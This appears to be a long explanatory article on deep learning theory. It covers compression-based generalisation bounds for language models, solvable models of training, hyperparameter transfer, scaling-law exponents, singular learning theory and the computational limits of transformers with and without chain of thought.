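| Quantisation gap | extra training loss from rounding the weights | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most 3.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats means the same uncertainty as a choice among 7 equally likely tokens, compared with 45 tokens at 3.8 nats and 50,000 for random guessing. The guarantee is far from vacuous, but it allows a much worse model than developers observe.

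Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They rounded the weights to 4 bits. Rounding broke the 12-billion-parameter model, so they excluded it. For the other models, the bound improved with size. The variation term was about 0.1, larger than in the estimate above, because the fitted curve for Σ levels off at 0.27. This makes the total 1.9.

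Only part of this improvement is in the generalisation gap. Larger models had a lower training loss, less variation between tokens and a smaller loss from rounding. But C ln V and the smoothing term make up most of the gap, and they stay the same size as long as N/D and b are constant. Proving that the gap shrinks towards zero would require a description whose length grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

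### Describing a model by how it learned

Rounding a model's weights cannot give such a short description, because it uses at least one bit per parameter, however little the model has learned. A billion-parameter network that has taken two training steps from a random start can be described briefly by the program, the random seed and two batches of data, even though its weights look almost as random as they did before training.

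An older method, prequential coding, describes a model through its training data. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network. The sender compresses each batch of data using the current network and transmits it, and both sides then train on it. The receiver ends up with the trained model, but the transmission also includes bits for every unpredictable detail of the text, including details that made no difference to the model.

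Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, remove most of that cost by letting the model write its own training data. The model they want to describe is called the student, and a stronger model trained on real data is called the teacher. Each training step works as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver both use the student to generate the same long list of candidate batches of text. The lists match because both sides use the same random seed.
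2. The sender, who also has the teacher, picks one candidate. The selection rule makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the position of that batch in the list.
4. Both sides train their copies of the student on the batch, so the copies remain identical.

The receiver needs neither the teacher nor the real data. The message takes about KL(Q‖P) bits, where Q is now the teacher's distribution over batches and P is the student's. Suppose the student assigns two possible next words probability 1/2 each, and the teacher assigns them 3/4 and 1/4. Sending a particular word would take 1 bit, but sending a word drawn at random with the teacher's probabilities takes about 0.19 bits per word when the batch is large. If the student and teacher agree, the message takes almost no bits, however unpredictable the text is.

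Sending a large model this way is impractical because the sender would have to search about 2^KL candidates for each batch. The bound requires only that the code exist, so Qiu and colleagues calculate its length without running it. They draw the batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code needs about 1 bit per parameter. Putting b = 1 into the sum above, with no rounding and the measured Σ, reduces the bound on the gap from 1.9 nats to about 0.7. Larger models need fewer bits per parameter, so the bound tightens as models grow. On web text split into single characters, it fell to 0.26 nats for a model with 247 million parameters. Random guessing among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56 nats. At equal loss, larger models also had shorter total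 descriptions. If the trend in the bound continued indefinitely, the gap would vanish, but the largest model tested had a billion parameters.

The same calculation also predicts the effect of repeating data. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the complexity penalty rose faster, so the best guarantee came after about one pass. Each further pass lengthens the model's description without adding new examples, as one would expect if the model had begun to memorise. But a rising upper bound does not prove that the true loss is rising, because the description can only get longer as training continues and so still includes information that the model has since forgotten.

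### Guarantees after reinforcement learning

Users want correct answers, which next-token loss measures only indirectly. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers.

The difficulty is that the model's answer is random, with probabilities that depend on the model itself. A standard trick separates the randomness from the model by adding an independent random number from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to the logarithm of each token's probability and choosing the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. One can draw all of these random numbers before choosing a model. An answer is then a fixed function of the model, the problem and the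 numbers, so the usual argument with Hoeffding's inequality and the weighted union bound applies.

The description also becomes much shorter, because it only has to cover the change from the base model. Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They first trained a teacher model on the problems by ordinary reinforcement learning. They then trained a student model to match the teacher's token probabilities, adjusting only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network. Finally, they rounded each of these 3,984 numbers to one of five levels. They chose five after trying ten different numbers of levels, so they added 4 bits to the description to record that choice.

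The guarantee is the student's measured accuracy minus a margin. The published theorem, at 95% confidence, gives these margins:

| Task | Training problems | Description (bits) | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

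The guaranteed accuracies are 6–11 points below the student's measured accuracy. About 2 points of each margin come from measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 training problems instead of all of them. The guaranteed accuracies are also 9–51 points above the base model's accuracy, so memorising the training problems cannot explain all of the student's improvement.

The guarantee doesn't show what the student learned. Scoring in the database task penalised malformed answers, and the base model averaged only 0.04, compared with a guarantee of 0.56 for the student. Part of that gain may come from learning the required format. The theorem also assumes that the base model was chosen independently of the training problems. Many of these problems come from public collections, and the assumption would fail if the base model's pre-training text included them.

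### What the numbers certify

Each of these guarantees applies to a stand-in for the model that developers set out to train. For LLaMA2 and Pythia the stand-in is a smoothed version with rounded weights, for requential coding it is the student, and for reinforcement learning it is a student that keeps 84–97% of its teacher's accuracy. The stand-ins may differ systematically from the originals. As Lotfi and colleagues compressed small models more heavily, the models lost the ability to reproduce random number sequences sooner than sequences generated by a rule. A stand-in may therefore lack many of the isolated facts that the original had memorised.

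Bazinet and colleagues show how to turn a guarantee about the stand-in into one about the original model. Whenever the original is wrong, either the stand-in is wrong too or the two disagree. So the original's error rate is at most the stand-in's error rate plus the rate at which they disagree, and measuring disagreement requires no labels. If a stand-in is wrong at most 10% of the time and disagrees with the original on 3% of 10,000 fresh inputs, the original is wrong at most about 14% of the time, after allowing for sampling error. They applied this method to image classifiers and to language models that classify product reviews, a task that is much easier to score than open-ended text.

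Testing on fresh cases is a simple alternative to all of these bounds for certifying performance. With 4,096 fresh problems, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 2 percentage points, and it applies as directly to the teacher as to the student. The compression bounds have the advantage that they use only training data and connect good performance on new data to a measurable property of the model.

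An agent's own actions can take it into contexts that are rare in the training text, and a bound on average next-token loss barely constrains the model's loss in those contexts. If one context in a million resembles the output of a half-finished software repair, a model that guessed randomly there would add only 0.00001 nats to its average loss. But a bug-fixing agent that makes an early mistake may spend the rest of the task in such contexts.

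Counting a whole task as one example, as in the test on fresh cases, avoids part of this. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the obstacles to PAC-Bayes bounds for agents: the steps within an episode are correlated, the loss depends on the states that the policy visits, and total rewards can vary widely. Zhu and colleagues avoid the first two obstacles when the environment always responds the same way to the same actions. The entire exchange is then a fixed function of the problem, the policy and the model's random numbers, which are drawn in advance. In their database task, for example, the model could query the database for up to five turns before answering. The argument also works for a random environment if its random numbers can also be drawn in advance.

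It fails when the environment changes between training and use, as live web services do. Zhu and colleagues exclude such cases. It also fails if an agent's work on one task affects later tasks, for example through a shared code base, because the tasks are no longer independent draws. Even in a fixed environment, whole tasks are hard to collect in large numbers. With 5,000 tasks instead of 456,285, the description of the mathematics student would give a margin of more than 70 percentage points.

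### Does compression imply generalisation?

The weighted bound guarantees a small gap between training loss and true loss for any model whose description is short relative to the data. The model must also have a low training loss to perform well. A program that always gives the same answer is extremely compressible, and its error on new data matches its error on the training data, but both are high.

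Researchers also use "compression" for other things, and the theorem doesn't cover them. A large literature asks how much information about an input survives in a network's hidden layers. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) surveys evidence that trained networks compress their features from layer to layer, and argues that a precise version of this property governs generalisation. Other results from the same year are less favourable:

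- *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) found strong correlations between accuracy and the information kept about the input, but some were positive and others negative, depending on the architecture and the dataset.
- *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) points to reversible networks, which can hardly compress their features but have generalised as well as the best networks of their time.
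- *Compression Through Time* (2026) found that prolonged compression could harm generalisation in recurrent networks that were already short of capacity.

These findings do not contradict the theorem, because a reversible network, which preserves all the information in each input, may still have a short description.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, seek a measure of a model's description length that can be computed from its training run. They use prequential coding, which encodes the training labels in blocks, each with a network trained on the earlier blocks. They then take the total code length and subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same labels with the final network. The difference, called prequential regret, is a rough count of the bits of information that went into the model. Finzi and colleagues had used a similar subtraction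 to estimate the information in the Pythia models, but without a proof that the result was a valid description length.

Yang and colleagues prove that the average regret is at least the description length of the trained parameters under the distribution that the same training procedure would produce from other possible labels. The proof assumes that the final network fits the training labels well and that its weights do not come close to revealing those labels. The assumption fails for networks that underfit or memorise strongly, and nobody can check it directly for a real network.

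In experiments with 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, the correlation between regret and the generalisation gap was 0.92. An earlier estimate of the information stored in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error.

These correlations are the main evidence for regret, because the accompanying bounds on test error are vacuous. The bounds include a term for the information needed to specify which examples were in the training set. Suppose a network gets every training example right and all n test examples wrong. The probability that a random split puts exactly those n examples in the test set is one divided by the number of possible splits, and the bounds exclude only events less likely than that. They therefore cannot rule out a test error of 100%. Yang and colleagues have also not tested regret on language models, where large-scale pre-training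 may make it less accurate to assume that the final network fits its training data closely.

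## What theory predicts about training

Bounds based on compressed size don't explain why gradient descent finds a compressible model. Explaining that requires following the weights during training. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of this process, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It treats training much as physics treats motion, with the network moving through the space of possible weights and the gradient of the loss acting as a force. It predicts coarse quantities, such as the loss after a given number of steps, in typical cases rather than the worst case.

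Training suits mathematical analysis unusually well because engineers specify the network, the loss and the update rule, and can record every weight at every step. But the billions of weights interact nonlinearly and depend on data that nobody can describe mathematically. Theorists therefore either simplify the network until they can solve the equations for its training, or measure real training runs and look for regularities to explain.

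### A network simple enough to solve

A network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity computes W₂W₁x. Like a single layer, it can represent only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the weights of the two layers multiply each other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved this case exactly in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

They used a standard matrix decomposition to split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, called modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has a strength s. In data about living things, a strong mode might link being an animal to several properties, such as moving and breathing, while a weak one might link being a canary to being yellow.

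Let a be the weight that the first layer gives to a mode, and b the weight that the second layer gives to it. The network has learned the mode when the product u = ab equals s. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

Each layer changes at a rate proportional to the other layer's weight, so if both weights start small, neither moves much at first. If a = b, then du/dt = 2u(s − u). Starting from u0, the solution is

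u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u0 − 1) e^(−2st)),

and the mode is half learned at t = ln(s/u0 − 1)/(2s). With u0 = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 takes about 1.0 time units and a mode of strength 1 about 3.5. If the data contain just these two modes, training goes as follows:

| Time | Strength 4 learned | Strength 1 learned | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% | 16.6 |
| 1.0 | 43% | 0.7% | 6.2 |
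| 1.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.97 |
| 2.5 | 100% | 13% | 0.76 |
| 3.5 | 100% | 52% | 0.23 |
| 5.0 | 100% | 96% | 0.002 |

The error drops steeply, hardly changes for a while and then drops again. In a single-layer network, du/dt = s − u, so both modes would be half learned at t = 0.69. The two networks can represent the same functions, so the second layer alone explains why strong patterns are learned earlier.

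This is one way gradient descent can find a simple solution. If training stops at t = 1.5, the network has learned one mode and almost nothing of the other. A matrix with one mode takes fewer numbers to write down than a matrix with two. If the weak modes are mostly noise, leaving them out also improves predictions on new data.

The solution is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the starting weights line up with the modes, and the two layers start in balance. Saxe and colleagues ran simulations outside these conditions, on a task with 32 inputs and hierarchically organised outputs. Linear networks with small random starting weights roughly followed the predicted curves, and so did networks with a nonlinear hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues warn that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task. No exact solution exists for the networks engineers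 use, but Levine describes a proof by Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues that a nonlinear two-layer network learning a function of only a few of its inputs also learns in stages. The wait before each stage depends on how many inputs the network must combine at once.

### Infinitely wide networks

Training also becomes solvable if the number of hidden units grows without limit. Suppose a network has n hidden units and its output is the sum of their contributions divided by √n. To raise the output by 1, each unit's outgoing weight has to change by only about 1/√n, because n such changes, each divided by √n, add up to 1. If the weights start at a size of about 1 and there are 10,000 units, each weight changes by about 1%. In the infinite limit the weights hardly move, but the output can still change as much as training requires.

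A straight-line approximation around the starting weights then stays accurate throughout training, and training becomes a form of linear regression with fixed features. Everything that matters about those features is in the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. It measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output at x. Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that, as width goes to infinity, this kernel no longer depends on the random starting weights and stays constant during training. One can then compute what the trained network would predict without training it. The theory also forecasts the average test error of such networks accurately, including double descent.

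A network with a constant kernel never learns new features. Telgarsky's *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory* illustrates this limitation with a problem in which each input has d coordinates with random signs, and the label depends only on whether two particular coordinates have the same sign. The usual kernels treat all pairs of coordinates alike, and there are about 500,000 pairs when d = 1,000, so the number of examples they need grows as d². Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024 that a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent needs only slightly more than order d examples, because its hidden units turn towards the two coordinates that matter. But the proof fails for the standard choice of starting weights and for labels that depend on three coordinates. Telgarsky lists the same comparison between kernels and practical networks, including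 transformers, as unsolved.

Dividing the sum by n instead of √n gives a different infinite limit. Each outgoing weight now has to change by about 1 to raise the output by 1, so the weights move substantially and the features change with them. Researchers call this regime rich and the constant-kernel regime lazy. Both also occur in finite networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with 3. Scaling the larger network's output down made its hidden units grow and cluster around the three target directions. When the output was scaled up, the units barely moved, although the loss still fell.

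Lazy theory poorly describes how a large model learns from scratch, but it has some uses after this initial training. There is evidence that fine-tuning a language model stays close to the linear regime, and some methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples use the tangent kernel.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

The theory of wide networks has had its clearest practical effect on the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training. One hyperparameter, the learning rate, sets the size of each gradient step. Trying twenty learning rates on the largest models would take too much compute, and the best rate for a narrow model is usually too high for a wide one.

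The reason is that a unit in a wide layer adds up many terms. Under random starting weights these terms partly cancel, but the changes made by a gradient step add up because they all push the output in a direction that lowers the loss. If every weight changes by the same amount, going from a width of 256 to 8,192 makes the effect of a step 32 times as large. Adam, a very common training algorithm, changes every weight by roughly the same amount, so its learning rate in the hidden layers should be 32 times smaller at the larger width.

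The maximal update parametrisation (μP) includes a factor of this kind in each layer's starting weights and learning rate. Engineers tune the remaining constants on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Simon and colleagues show results for transformers trained on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. As the models got wider, the best learning rate fell under standard settings but stayed nearly constant under μP.

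Greg Yang and Edward Hu, who introduced μP, proved that as width grows, any scaling under which training neither blows up nor stalls makes the features either freeze or keep changing. μP is the scaling that keeps them changing. The theorem applies in the limit and doesn't establish how wide a model must be before its best learning rate settles down, so the success of hyperparameter transfer at practical widths is an experimental finding that is only partly explained. Depth is less settled, because dividing each layer's contribution by either the depth or the square root of the depth gives a stable limit, but transformers trained in these two ways end up with different solutions.

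A similar rule covers batch size, the number of examples used in each step. With plain stochastic gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the path of training almost unchanged. For algorithms like Adam, theory suggests multiplying the learning rate by √2 instead of doubling it.

### The edge of stability

Suppose the loss along some direction is a parabola with curvature c. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20. A curvature of 19 multiplies the distance by −0.9 at each step, so the oscillation dies out. A curvature of 21 multiplies it by −1.1, and after 50 steps the distance is 117 times as large.

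Textbook analyses of gradient descent assume that the curvature of the loss stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training three kinds of network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using the full dataset at every step. They tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction. At every learning rate they tested, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value, but training did not diverge.

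The loss vw²/2, with two weights v and w, shows how this is possible. Its curvature in the direction of w is v. The gradient with respect to v is w²/2, so every step lowers v unless w is zero. When w starts to oscillate wildly, v falls quickly until it is back under the threshold. Alex Damian and colleagues generalised this argument using third derivatives of the loss.

It is less clear why the sharpness rises in the first place. Theorists have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues showed that smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature closely matches the whole path of training in realistic networks, for several training algorithms. These results, too, are for training that uses the full dataset at every step. Language models are trained on small random batches, and no comparable account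 of that kind of training exists yet.

### Scaling laws and their exponents

The regularity that developers depend on most is one that nobody has derived from first principles. The final loss L of a language model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, closely follows

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred training runs in 2022 and got E = 1.69 nats, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is about 0.08 and the data term about 0.16, so the predicted loss is 1.94 nats.

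Developers use such fits to decide how to split computation between parameters and data. Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D. With these exponents, L is lowest when a tenfold increase in computation goes into 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data. Analyses of this kind produced the rule of training on about 20 tokens per parameter. The exponents are hard to estimate precisely, though. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-examined the same runs in 2024 and estimated β at 0.37. Halving the data term takes 12 times as much data if β is 0.28 but less than 7 times as much if it is 0.37.

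Several theories could explain the power law. Eric Michaud and colleagues suppose that a model learns many separate skills, starting with those needed most often in text. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), a model with the first n skills still fails in a share of cases proportional to n^−a. With a = 0.3, ten times as many skills would halve the remaining loss. Other theories derive the exponent from the number of dimensions along which the data really vary, or from the way networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions. All of these theories predict power laws, so observing one does little to decide between them, and predicting the exponent's value is a harder test. Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues even found power laws after training on random walks, where the data had no obvious power law.

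Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do this for the data exponent. Their argument has four steps:

1. The correlation between two tokens that are n positions apart fades as n^−κ.
2. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√D. The model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2κ)), and it cannot make use of context further back than that.
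3. The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its lowest possible value as n^−γ.
4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3, the loss above its minimum shrinks as D^(−γ/(2κ)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values γ = 0.325 and κ = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much data should then make the usable context 3.7 times as long and cut the excess loss by about 35%. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch matched these exponents to within the margins of error, about 0.01 and 0.03, over most of the range tested.

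This is the best evidence so far that the exponents come from the data, but it has limits. There are too many long contexts to measure γ by counting them, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. Several quite different kinds of model gave the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. Step 4 also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. Their experiments supported this assumption, but they did not prove it, and they expect it to fail for shallow networks and fixed kernels. The usable context in the experiments was a few tens of tokens, while current models can read 100,000 or more.

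The exponent for parameters needs a separate theory. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derive exact scaling laws for a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it. The model represents tokens by random vectors of limited length, and token frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few tokens are very common and most are rare. The predicted curves closely match measurements on real text, but a model that uses only the previous token leaves out most of what language models do. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), rigorous theory has progressed from linear regression to shallow networks that learn features, but does not yet cover transformers or attention. There is also no adequate theory for repeated passes over the same data, a gap that is becoming urgent as developers run short of new text.

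### Singular learning theory

Two networks can have the same loss and compute their answers in different ways. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory addresses which solution a learner favours. It applies to a Bayesian learner, which averages over all settings of the weights instead of picking one. Settings that fit the data better count for more in the average.

The central quantity is the learning coefficient λ. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best possible shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero, so a small λ means that good settings are plentiful. In the first of Levine's two examples, the loss is w², so the good settings form an interval of length 2√ε and λ = 1/2. More generally, a model with d weights and a single best setting at the bottom of a quadratic bowl has λ = d/2. In the second example, the loss is a²b², which is zero whenever either weight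 is zero. The good settings form a cross whose area shrinks as √ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, so λ is still 1/2 even though there are two weights. Neural networks have many redundancies like this. For example, when all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output.

Watanabe proved that the learner's expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n after n examples. For a model with a million weights trained on 100 million examples, the excess loss would be 0.005 nats if the best setting of the weights were an isolated point, but 0.0002 nats if λ were 20,000. Encoding the data with the learner's predictions takes about λ ln n extra nats, so λ is also related to prequential regret. A small λ is another precise sense in which a model with many parameters can be simple.

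The theorem assumes independent examples, a large n and realizability. More importantly, engineers train with gradient descent, and nobody has proved that it favours solutions with a small λ. Levine poses this as an open problem for the deep linear network, where one can at least calculate the training path exactly.

Researchers estimate a local learning coefficient around the solution that training reached. They continue gradient descent from there with random noise added to each step, and measure how far the loss rises on average. If the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss, the average rise is small and the estimate is low. The estimate often jumps during training, and researchers interpret these jumps as the formation of new internal structure. Most of this work has used small networks, although related estimators have identified tens of thousands of candidate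 structures in a language model with a billion parameters. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, hopes that the theory will help people interpret and align trained models. It is currently a research tool, and developers do not use it to train models.

### Is a satisfactory theory possible?

Nearly all of these results concern new data from the same source as the training data. Levine gives a standard example of a case they don't cover. An agent learned to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right. "Go right" and "go to the coin" fit the training data equally well, and no theory predicts which of them gradient descent will find in an ordinary network.

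OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, is mainly concerned with this kind of generalisation. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote on 6 September 2026 that "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization", and thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. The essay describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them. It concludes that being able to test alignment methods is arguably more important at present than the methods themselves, since nobody can prove that good behaviour in training will carry over to new situations.

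Simon and colleagues had already conceded much of this in April. They write that no framework can reliably predict scaling exponents in realistic settings, and they list as an open problem whether deep learning minimises any definite measure of complexity. But they dispute that a theory is impossible or not worth the effort.

Critics object that decades of work have failed to produce a theory of deep learning. Proponents reply that today's large models and the regularities seen in them are recent, and that other major sciences also took decades to develop. This is a reason to keep trying, but it isn't evidence of success. Critics also complain that solvable networks are far too primitive to help explain language models. Proponents answer this better, pointing out that a theory of one part can be useful before there is a theory of the whole, as hyperparameter transfer shows.

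Some critics say that a model's high-level behaviour matters most, and that equations about weights cannot capture it. Simon and colleagues accept that behaviour needs its own study. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the reverse-engineering of trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. On this view, Pachocki's question of whether an agent keeps to its principles in an unfamiliar situation belongs to psychology, so even a complete learning mechanics might not answer it directly.

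They also consider whether AI will work out the theory before people do. They think breakthroughs are more likely to come from human experts working with AI, and that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. AI has since become much better at mathematics. Turing Post's *We Don't Know What They Know* describes how, in September 2026, OpenAI reported a solution to the Navier–Stokes prize problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI says that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and that producing a version of the proof a computer could check took another 17. But mathematicians had already stated exactly what a solution to that problem would have to prove, whereas researchers have yet to agree on what a theorem about generalisation beyond the training data should say.

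## What a transformer can compute, and what it can learn to compute

Inputs longer than any the model saw in training depart from the training data in a way that is easy to define exactly. Theorists have proved a good deal about this case for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. The case raises three separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

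- Expressivity: does any setting of the weights compute the function?
- Learnability: does training find such a setting?
- Length generalisation: does the trained model still compute the function on longer inputs?

### Why universal approximation says little

In 1989, George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved the best-known theorem on expressivity: a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Later theorems extend this to transformers with fixed-length inputs.

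"Enough units" may mean an absurdly large number. The construction that fits any labels on n inputs with about 2n weights can also answer any yes-or-no question about 100-bit strings, by listing the answer for every string. That would take about 2.5 × 10^30 weights, and 101-bit strings would need another network.

If a different network is allowed for each input length, saying that networks can compute something means very little. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives an example with circuits. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it ever stops. But if the programs are numbered, the answer for program n is either yes or no, so the circuit for inputs of length n can ignore its input and always give that answer. A correct circuit therefore exists for every n, even though no algorithm can find them all. To be informative,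 a theorem has to fix the model, or at least a simple rule for building it, as the input grows.

### What fits into one pass

A transformer turns each token into a vector and sends the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of the vectors at earlier positions, an operation called attention, and applies a small network to the result. All positions do this at the same time, so transformers train quickly on parallel hardware. But one pass has only as many sequential steps as there are layers, however long the input is.

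The matching class, TC0, contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, where depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (1 if more than half of the inputs are 1), and each can read any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input length n, such as n³. In the uniform version of the class, one simple procedure must generate the circuits for all input lengths, which rules out the trick with Turing's problem.

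Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, computing with on the order of log n bits of precision on n tokens, can solve only problems in uniform TC0. A model needs about that much precision to identify any position in its input. For 100,000 tokens, this takes 17 bits. The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit. Averaging over n positions requires adding n numbers, which circuits with majority gates can do at a fixed depth. Stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth fixed.

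TC0 includes counting, sorting and multiplying long numbers. It probably leaves out tasks that consist of many small steps in sequence.

### Rearranging five cups

Five different cups stand in a row, and each instruction rearranges them in one of the 120 possible ways, for example by swapping the first two. The task is to work out where each cup ends up after n instructions. A person would update the arrangement n times.

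David Barrington proved in 1986 that this task is as hard as any in the class NC1, whose circuits have two-input gates and depth proportional to log n. The proof turns logical formulas into lists of instructions. Consider a sequence that performs a move a, then a move b, then undoes a, then undoes b. If either move leaves every cup in place, the cups end where they started. If a swaps the first two cups and b swaps the second and third, some cups end up elsewhere. The sequence therefore acts as an AND gate. Nesting such sequences gives deeper formulas, and a formula ten levels deep becomes a list of 4^10, or about a million, instructions. With five cups, suitable moves keep working at any depth, but with four or fewer, the nested sequences have no effect beyond a few levels. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that following a finite-state machine and evaluating Boolean expressions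 both reduce to this task.

A fixed-depth transformer that solved the task in one pass at every length would therefore put all of NC1 inside TC0. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but *Looped Transformers* (November 2026) still treats this as a conjecture, so the limit on transformers is conditional on it. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nobody has even shown that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

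Unlike many worst-case results, this one doesn't depend on contrived inputs. One can disguise any list of instructions as a random one by inserting a random instruction and its reverse between neighbours, then merging each original instruction with the inserted ones next to it. The list's overall effect stays the same, apart from a last random instruction that one can undo afterwards. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach. For long random lists of the 60 rearrangements of five items made of an even number of swaps, the ceiling is 1/60, the same as guessing, provided that NC1 is larger than TC0.

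### A little more depth

The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while real inputs have a limited length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate how many layers are enough for a given length. Their construction combines instructions in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that 1,024 instructions take 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. It uses 4 layers per round plus 5 more, or 45 layers for 1,024 instructions. By the same count, 32 layers are enough for 64 instructions and 80 layers for about 262,000.

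They also trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists and recorded how many instructions into a list each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. Width was a poor substitute for depth, since doubling the width of six-layer models added only about 7 instructions.

A model can also gain depth by repeating the same block of layers, with more repeats for longer inputs. Such a looped transformer can track cups through any number of rearrangements with fixed weights, and can decide whether a path connects two points in a network. But the construction for paths needs n³ blank tokens as workspace, so a network of 1,000 points would need a billion of them.

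### Written tokens as memory

Ordinary language models get more sequential steps by generating text. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use everything written so far. For the cups, the model can write the current arrangement after each instruction. Each pass has to find the last arrangement and the next instruction, and apply the instruction to the arrangement, which takes a fixed number of layers.

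*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) extends this to any algorithm by having the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape of cells and a head that reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves one cell left or right. At each machine step, the transformer writes one token recording the symbol written and the move, rather than writing out the whole tape. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the latest step at which the head was there, and copies the symbol written then. Suppose the machine writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. The head is now over the second cell, where the machine last wrote B.

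With n the input length, the number of tokens written before the answer determines what a fixed-depth transformer can solve:

| Tokens written | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Order of log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Order of n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| A power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
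| No limit | Everything any computer can compute |

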